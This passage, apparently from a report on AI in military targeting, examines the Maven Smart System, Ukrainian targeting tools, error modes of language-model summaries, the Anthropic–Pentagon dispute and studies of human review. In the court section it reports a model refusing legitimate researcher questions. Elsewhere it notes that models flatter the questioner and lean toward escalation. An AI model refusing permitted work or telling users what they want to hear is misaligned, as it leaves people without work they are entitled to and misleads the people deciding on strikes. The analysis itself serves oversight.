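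Giving the estimate as a range would show how uncertain it is. A commander who sees "between zero and ten" has reason to have someone watch the house, whereas one who sees "five" may treat the number as settled. If the ranking treats civilian harm as one more term in a weighted sum, a sufficiently valuable target will outrank one that could be attacked without harming civilians, however many civilians the first attack is expected to harm. Proportionality does allow greater expected harm for a greater military advantage, but a person has to make that comparison for each attack.

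### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known software for ranking and presenting targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the platform from Maven's recognition models, which are one of many sources that feed it.

The platform combines sources that analysts used to consult separately, sometimes by collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff had once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that getting from a detection to an attack used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

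On the public evidence, Maven handles a detection roughly as follows. A recognition model marks an object in a satellite image or drone video, and the mark appears on the map. An analyst checks the label and can correct it. If the object looks like a target, a user selects it and moves it into a targeting workflow, where staff can approve or reject targets and rank them by priority. The software then compares the aircraft and other weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, and proposes a ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* calls this function the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and reports that it also proposes munitions. Once someone with the authority has approved the attack, a user can send the order from the same screen, follow the attack on video and store the damage assessment.

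Ranking weapons depends on values as much as ranking targets does. Suppose a jet with a 900-kilogram bomb can reach a target in eight minutes, and a drone with a small missile needs twenty. The software would put the jet first if it sorts by time, but the drone first if it sorts by expected civilian harm. The three criteria that CSIS takes from the Pentagon's demonstrations all concern speed and reach. The software in service may still account for civilian harm, because public demonstrations omit a lot and CSIS reports that Maven displays information about civilian populations.

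Users can also affect the target list before it is ranked. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of Maven's development published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that operators choose which algorithms to run on the data. Soldiers switched some off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires users who know what good performance looks like.

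Little public information exists about how strikes are approved. Probasco describes a digital workflow in which the chain of command must approve a request before a strike. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, includes Palantir's statement that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Neither account explains how many people must approve, what each person sees, or whether the software would block an order if a lawyer had not signed off. These details matter a great deal because the software could either enforce a check, such as by blocking a request that lacks a recent image of the site, or merely record that someone clicked "approved".

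### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco's study, which reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains.

The evidence for the comparison is weaker than its fame suggests. Probasco's team wanted to find out how the army and its contractors had managed to build the system. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps had been refining the software in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The study does not define "performance", give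 figures for either cell or cite a source for the comparison. "Performance" could mean targets per day, time per target or something else.

Even with a good measure, results from an exercise might not hold in a war. Organisers know where the practice targets are and can make sure that no civilians live beside them. In Iraq, staff had to work out what a building was for, and some of those 2,000 people may have been doing that. The figure of 20 also leaves out some of the people whose work the new cell relied on. At least 21 companies contributed to the software, and Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments. Some of the work therefore moved from the cell to contractors, who did it in advance.

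The comparison supports a narrower claim, that a small team with Maven can pass targets through a workflow at a rate that once took a far larger team. This is plausible, since much of the old work was copying data between systems. But the comparison doesn't measure error rates, and the program's leaders were not mainly looking for them. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it does not measure rigour.

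Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth, the former NGA director, said Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, which is a much easier goal because generating recommendations doesn't require anyone to judge them.

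Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software. He told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's French report *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine the evidence for a target in 14 seconds, so if the claim is true, it must describe matching aircraft and weapons to targets that other people have already checked.

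### How widely US forces use Maven

The US military's use of Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract for thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. By May 2025, Maven had more than 20,000 users. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and linked the growth to the war with Iran.

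Most of these people probably do not choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. About 5,500 Marines used the system in one month of the summer, and all of the service's commands have had access since October.

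The Pentagon has also made Maven harder to drop. In March 2026 deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that by the end of September it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own budget line. He moved its oversight from the NGA to Stanley's office. The ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract had already risen in 2025 from $480 million to $1.3 billion. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

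Officials' strike counts give some idea of the pace in Iran:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 72 hours | about 1,000 | 330 |
| Next 34 days | about 11,000 | 320 |

The last two rows are calculated from Terrill's figure of more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours and Stanley's figure, as Harper reports it, of 13,000 in 38 days. They are rough, partly because an earlier count gave 13,000 for US and Israeli forces together in the first month. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But many of the first day's targets may already have been on file, so the later average of about 320 a day is a better guide to how fast Maven helps staff find and rank new ones. The supply of aircraft and bombs must also have limited that average.

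### Ukraine's Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Ukraine uses several programs for the work that Maven combines in one, partly because volunteers and small companies built many of the Ukrainian tools separately after Russia first invaded in 2014.

| System | Main job | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | The whole path from detection to attack, mainly at headquarters | Possible targets, and a ranking of weapons for each |
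| Delta | A shared map of the battlefield with live drone video | Detections in the video; help with choosing a means of attack |
| Kropyva | A map and artillery calculator on a tablet, for small units and gun crews | Aiming data for a target that somebody has already chosen |
| GIS Arta | Passing fire missions to artillery units | Which unit is best placed to fire |

Delta is the system closest to Maven. Its video module, Vezha, runs the Avengers recognition software, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that automatic analysis can cut the time analysts need to find signs of the enemy in images by up to 90%. The ministry says that prioritisation algorithms help select the means of attack and that a person makes the final decision to engage, but it does not explain what the algorithms prioritise. It calls the time from detection to attack the primary measure of effectiveness. A system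 built around that measure will tend to favour targets that forces can hit quickly over more important ones that take longer to check.

The volunteer group Army SOS developed Kropyva, a program that calculates how to aim a gun at a position the crew enters. It does not rank targets, and it adds little pressure to choose one over another. But if the crew enters the position of a wrongly chosen target, the program still calculates how to aim at it.

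GIS Arta takes a reported target and looks for the unit that can best attack it, given the location, range and readiness of the guns. Journalists have compared it to a taxi app. In 2022 its supporters said that it had cut the time for a fire mission from about 20 minutes to one, though there appears to be no independent measurement. This kind of matching needs little or no machine learning. It relies mostly on measurements, such as whether a battery is in range, so people can check its results more easily than a score for military value. The people who report and approve the target still decide whether it deserves an attack.

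Ukraine also offers the clearest public example of how weights change behaviour. The government awards drone units points for confirmed hits, and the units can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. In 2025 it doubled the points for killing an enemy infantryman from six to twelve because it wanted units to target infantry more often. Nobody ordered a particular attack, but the change made infantry more attractive targets for every participating unit. Changing a weight inside targeting software can have the same effect, and the units that use the software may never learn of the change.

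### NATO and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. An alliance has more trouble agreeing on ranking weights than a single country does, because its members differ on what they may lawfully attack and how much civilian harm they will accept. Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and clearance, which Probasco writes helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. But this also means that two officers may see different evidence for the same target. If a Dutch officer approves a target whose main source only Americans may see, that approval is a weaker check than a second signature suggests.

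Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military describe the concept of multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in an opponent's forces, such as a communications hub that many units depend on, and direct strikes at them. Under this concept, a target has high military value if much else would fail without it. Many such hubs also serve civilians, so a ranking on this basis would tend to put shared power and communications networks near the top unless somebody weighted or limited civilian harm. The concept describes what Chinese planners want, but there appears to be no reliable public account of how any Chinese system in service ranks its targets or who approves them.

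## Language models in the targeting process

Since 2024, US defence agencies have had large language models that can try to explain in a paragraph how twenty reports about a building fit together. Image recognition, which marks objects such as trucks in images, and target databases, which list everything on file about a building, cannot do this. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly.

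### Questions, summaries and drafts

According to CSIS, language models appear mainly to let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language and to let the software look for patterns across more data. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections from image recognition and find patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

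Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool, Maven Threads, works with documents that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists briefings, draft reports and written explanations among the advertised uses of language models in military decision support. In targeting, a model could draft the part of a target folder that describes what a site is for and the supporting evidence.

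Newsmax reports that a much wider range of people can use Maven because it accepts questions in plain language. An officer no longer has to know which data feed holds the answer, but may not realize that the software left some feeds out of its search.

Language models may be most valuable for comparing sources, because a user can ask whether anything contradicts a site's military label, as the business listings did at Minab.

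### One query, from records to answer

Suppose sixty passages in an armed force's files mention building 12, and an analyst types, "Summarise the evidence that building 12 is a rocket store." Systems that answer questions from documents usually take four steps, and Maven's tools probably work similarly.

1. The software searches the files. It has already turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same with the question and picks the closest passages, say ten of the sixty.
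2. It puts these ten passages, the question and some standing instructions, such as "cite your sources", into one long text called the prompt.
3. The model continues this text word by word. Its answer can draw on the ten passages and on whatever it learned in training, but not on the other fifty.
4. The software shows the answer with links to the passages, and the analyst can copy it into the target folder.

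In the third step, the model calculates

P(answer | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × ...

and so on to the last word. These probabilities describe how well the words continue the text. A true sentence often continues it well, but so can a false one. The table gives an example of each of four common errors.

| In the records | In the answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Men carried boxes into the building | Men carried rocket parts into the building | Invented fact |
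| Six reports of soldiers, and one remark that children arrive every morning | Soldiers use the building | Omission |
| Some evidence for a rocket store and some for a clinic | A case for the rocket store | Agreement with the user's assumption |
| Three reports that repeat one informant's guess from March | Several sources confirm the store | Lost source references |

A language model can invent facts while it writes. "Rocket parts" is a likely phrase in a text about a rocket storage site, so the model may use it where the source report mentions only boxes. Telling the model to rely on the source passages makes this less common but does not rule it out.

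The search can cause omissions because it favours passages that resemble the question. A remark about children barely resembles a question about rockets, so it may be among the fifty passages that the model never receives. Some records may not be searchable. The 2019 remark about the Minab site was in a tool with no link to the main target database, so a model connected only to that database would have missed it too.

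The analyst causes the third error by asking only for evidence of a rocket store. In her interview with Bateman, Manson said that algorithms tend to agree with the questioner. A better question would be "What is building 12 used for?", and the analyst could then ask for the best evidence that the building is civilian. Manson also mentioned a safeguard in which the model checks its own answer before showing it. This can catch a slip such as the one about the rocket parts, but the model would be checking against the same ten passages, so it would still miss what is in the other fifty.

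Losing track of sources can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the odds that building 12 is a rocket store are even, and an informant's report multiplies them by 4. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all three repeat one informant, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. When a language model's answer says only "several sources", the analyst can't tell which case applies. The answer may also link to a real report that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. And if the analyst saves the answer in the folder the model searches, next month's search may retrieve it as if it were a new report.

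### Why a summary is harder to check than a box

A box on an image makes one claim and shows the evidence for it. An analyst who doubts the label "truck" can look at the pixels inside the box, which may take a few seconds. A one-page summary might make twenty claims, with the evidence in documents that the reader has not opened. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is right is

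0.98^20 = 67%

so one page in three contains at least one error. At two minutes per claim, checking the page takes 40 minutes, and the model was supposed to save that time. Showing the original wording beside each sentence would make the check faster. It would not help with omissions, though, because a reader can find those only by going back to the records that the summary left out.

A language model's writing gives little warning that a claim is unreliable. An analyst can see that an image is blurred and treat it with caution, but a model can write equally smooth sentences from a good report and a rumour. Comparing a detector's confidence scores with labelled images shows whether the scores are calibrated. A language model's probabilities are harder to check this way because they apply to words rather than to claims. If the model divides its probability between "rocket store" and "missile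 depot", each phrase looks doubtful even though the combined probability of the claim they both express is high.

The Pentagon tests language models before using them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the procedure for Anthropic's model Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the AI company and the Pentagon. Before a new version enters service, the Pentagon and cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Testers could measure omissions by hiding one contradictory record among sixty and counting how often the model's answers mention it.

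Such tests matter more as the questions put to models become more ambitious. Manson said the US military is beginning to try models on questions such as whether a plan will work, and that several studies have found that models tend towards escalation. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with her, adds that the military knows about the models' invented facts, bias, escalation and excessive agreement but lacks sufficient fixes for any of them.

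### Claude in the war with Iran

US commanders have confirmed on the record, without naming Claude, that they used AI in the war. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said processes that used to take hours and sometimes days now took seconds. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, as saying the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Manson points out in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the two men did not name Maven either.

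Court records confirm that the Pentagon has used Claude, but not its role in particular strikes. The parties in the California case agree that the Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in an order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

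The claim that US forces used Claude through Maven in Iran comes from journalists, mostly citing unnamed sources. Manson has reported it from her own sources. CNBC reported that Anthropic's models supported operations in Iran even after the company's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The claim is probably true, since Claude had supplied Maven's language features until then and the military had months to phase it out.

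Less is known about what Claude did. Manson said that language models were speeding up the processes that lead to a quick decision, not finding the targets through computer vision. Vision of Humanity says that Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. Maven had its map and recognition models years before Palantir and Anthropic became partners in November 2024, so NDTV is misleading when it calls Claude the "brain" of Maven and says that Palantir built Maven over it. There appears to be no public record of what staff asked Claude during the war or how it answered, so outsiders can't tell whether a faulty summary contributed to any strike.

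### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

Manson's best-known figures, which come from the NGA, are that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS attributes the fivefold increase to an anonymous NGA official, who said it came on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

The figure of 5,000 targets a day refers to targets processed, not attacked. Strike counts from the war with Iran rule out 5,000 attacks a day. The count was about 1,000 on the first day, and Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a Ukrainian summary of an extract from Manson's book, does, however, describe American forces as "hitting" the first thousand.

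GZERO Media does not define the word. It could refer to targets that staff looked at and dismissed, to finished target folders, or to targets ready for a commander's decision. The figure is most plausibly the number of targets that Maven and its users can move through the workflow in a day. Language models could raise this number without finding more targets, by shortening the reading and writing that follow a detection. The figure also describes the system's capacity, and the military may never have needed that much.

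Handling 5,000 targets in 24 hours means one about every 17 seconds, but each can get more attention than that because many people work at once. If 500 people each spent eight hours a day on the task, every target could get 48 minutes of one person's time. With 20 people, it would get less than two minutes. The NGA's figures do not include the number of people, so they do not show how carefully anyone checks a target. GZERO Media describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

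Processing targets faster also produces more errors unless accuracy improves. If 1% of processed targets are wrong, going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day raises the daily number of wrong ones from 10 to 50. Reviewers who used to miss one in five of these errors would have to miss only one in 25 to let through no more than before.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military may use Claude. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban would stop Claude from summarising the evidence on a target for an officer who then decides whether to attack.

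Anthropic gave different reasons for the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, though this objection could disappear as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfect model, because he believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

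The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a supplier should have no veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two bans would have done little to restrict it at the time. But contracts need interpretation, and a company and a commander might disagree during an operation about whether a human was sufficiently involved.

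Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Such a requirement would be a serious defect, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

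Anthropic also could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. This is a reason to worry less that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, but it also made the bans a weak safeguard, because the company could not directly observe whether the military was breaking them.

### The designation and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

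Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Two law firm analyses explain how the courts reached opposite results: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the second ruling, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

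| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier pose a malicious threat? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The failed negotiations led to the designation, not the criticism |

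The courts differed over malice partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute the California court's reading of the first law. The courts drew conflicting conclusions about free speech from the same events.

The D.C. Circuit considered it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe, the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had such a problem in 2025. But it was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and the California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the model in Maven, although any language model could refuse a legitimate request. Users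 can see a refusal and turn to another tool or read the reports themselves, but they may not notice when a model leaves something out.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage AI companies from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

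### Replacing Claude

In March, the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Michael said the military had depended on a single AI supplier and that connecting another to classified systems takes a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. In mid-2026, CSIS said it was still unclear which of these models, if any, would be available in Maven.

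On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker. Clubic reported that Palantir has also said the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models. Michael's answer does not rule out other uses, and government agencies have worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model good at finding weaknesses in software. He also said Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That does not match the California court's account, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute, although he may have been referring to the company's standard terms.

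Palantir says its software works with many different models, but those models may make different mistakes. A new model given the same ten passages on building 12 may leave out a different passage or give more weight to the informant. Staff who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for its replacement, and the military will have to repeat its tests.

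## How people review what the software recommends

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, GZERO Media reports. This protects civilians only if somebody notices when the software is wrong. A reviewer can fail by approving a wrong recommendation or by refusing a correct one, so a useful measure has to include both:

value of review = P(refuse | wrong recommendation) − P(refuse | correct recommendation)

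A reviewer's score is the share of wrong recommendations they refuse minus the share of correct ones they refuse. Someone who refuses 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones scores 0.75. Someone who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero, as does someone who tosses a coin, on average. No armed force appears to have published these two rates for its own targeting staff, so the evidence comes from experiments, a few insiders' accounts and rough calculations about review time.

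### What a reviewer needs

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) describe a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees no weapon and does nothing further. Wood and Rebera use the example to explain why the same software would be more dangerous inside an autonomous weapon. The officer caught the error because he had time to watch the video, evidence besides the software's flag, some idea that the software could be wrong, and the freedom not to act on the flag.

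As with outdated target records, extra time does little to help a reviewer who has no new evidence to examine. The video gave the officer new evidence, but the software had analysed the same video, so that evidence was only partly independent. If the software mistook a tripod for a rifle because the picture was blurred, the officer might make the same mistake.

Wood and Rebera call neural networks opaque because neither users nor developers can reliably trace how an input led to an output. A reviewer can manage without tracing it if he knows where the software tends to fail, for example in snow or with crane lorries. This knowledge can go out of date when developers retrain the model, which they may do within weeks or months, before anyone has fully examined the previous version.

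The right to refuse a recommendation means little if refusing takes much longer than approving, or if superiors are demanding more targets, as officers in Gaza said theirs did. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, published an imagined scene in which an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that the software rates at 0.94. The legal adviser gets thirty seconds. No written procedure covers questioning the recommendation, so the officer improvises, using some of the ninety seconds to radio a question to the partner force's intelligence staff. The strike goes well only because this officer thought to ask. A written procedure would have given a less inventive officer a way to question the recommendation too.

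Wood and Rebera add that people "in the loop" may be unable to follow every step that matters, or may be too slow to intervene, just as a person is too slow to stop a high-frequency share trade. People may also trust the machine too much to think of intervening.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain both kinds of error for military users in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

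An analyst commits an error of commission if she approves an attack on a lorry labelled "launcher" although the picture shows crates of vegetables. She commits an error of omission if she doesn't look for protected sites beside a warehouse because the map marks none, and so misses a clinic that opened next door last month. Studying each recommendation more closely would help her catch the first error, but she can find the clinic only by searching for things the software hasn't flagged. Some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike, and if they took the absence of a flag as reassurance, they made an error of omission.

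Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two reasons why people over-rely on software. The first is that thinking takes effort, which people tend to avoid where they can. The second, which they call moral buffering, is that an officer who follows the system can share the blame for a mistake with whoever decided to buy it, and so finds the mistake easier to live with. They also worry that people who hand over hard decisions for years will lose the skill of making them, and will then have to rely on the software.

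People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly classified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, disregarded this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

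Distrusting software can be the less cautious choice, as the Vincennes case shows. Refusing a recommendation to attack leaves the target alive, but on the Vincennes the software's output was a reason not to fire. The case is weaker evidence that people are generally averse to algorithms, because a crew that believes it is under attack may disregard anything that contradicts this belief, including a colleague's report. Kahn and colleagues also discuss the case in only one sentence.

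### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

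Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. Some features were partly or fully hidden.

In most trials, participants gave a first answer and then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested for these conditions or as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In the remaining trials, they were told that their team could not be reached, and their first answer stood.

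To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

| AI advice in the easier trials | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| All trials, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| The same as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share where the advice was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
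| Advice was right, but the participant did not switch to it | 229 | 718 |
| The same as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets gave in to wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, and in an estimated 8.3% of trials where the advice was wrong. The 8.3% is the better measure of the risk, because including trials where the advice was right understates it by about half. This estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%) and the public (15.0% to 21.3%) do not overlap.

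The figures of about 45% need more caution because they seem to include participants who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues count all these cases as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' trials, as random assignment implies, it was right in 258. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. At the same rate, they would have begun about 59 of the 258 trials with a wrong answer, far fewer than the 229 counted as aversion.

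On these assumptions, cadets switched to the right answer in 29 trials and stuck to a wrong one in about 30. They would have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and followed about 10% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer. This suggests they told good advice from bad fairly well, and makes aversion look only a little more common than automation bias. The calculation is rough because cadets' accuracy under time pressure may have differed from their accuracy in practice.

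Cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4% respectively. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. Armed forces should want their personnel to take evidence of testing into account, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

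### Why cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. Their results give this explanation mixed support. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, individual differences in AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been more discerning because of motivation, selection or habits of attention they had before they arrived.

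Skill may also explain the gap. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would get about 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of skill.

The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. The researchers argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft by its wings requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI could have changed in those three years.

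The participants were also cadets, not targeting officers. They took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, with no one demanding results and no lives at stake. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the software's label first. Committing to an answer probably makes people more willing to defend it, so the experiment may understate how often they would accept a wrong label already on the screen.

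Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents. It found that people with the least AI background were slightly more inclined to reject the algorithm, while people with a little knowledge tended to over-trust it. That tendency levelled off among those with the most knowledge.

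If the curve holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to AI could make them worse reviewers than no training. But the top of the curve is less informative about real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### Experiments with people in uniform

The largest experimental study of military personnel found evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by Yahli Shereshevsky,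 one of the researchers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

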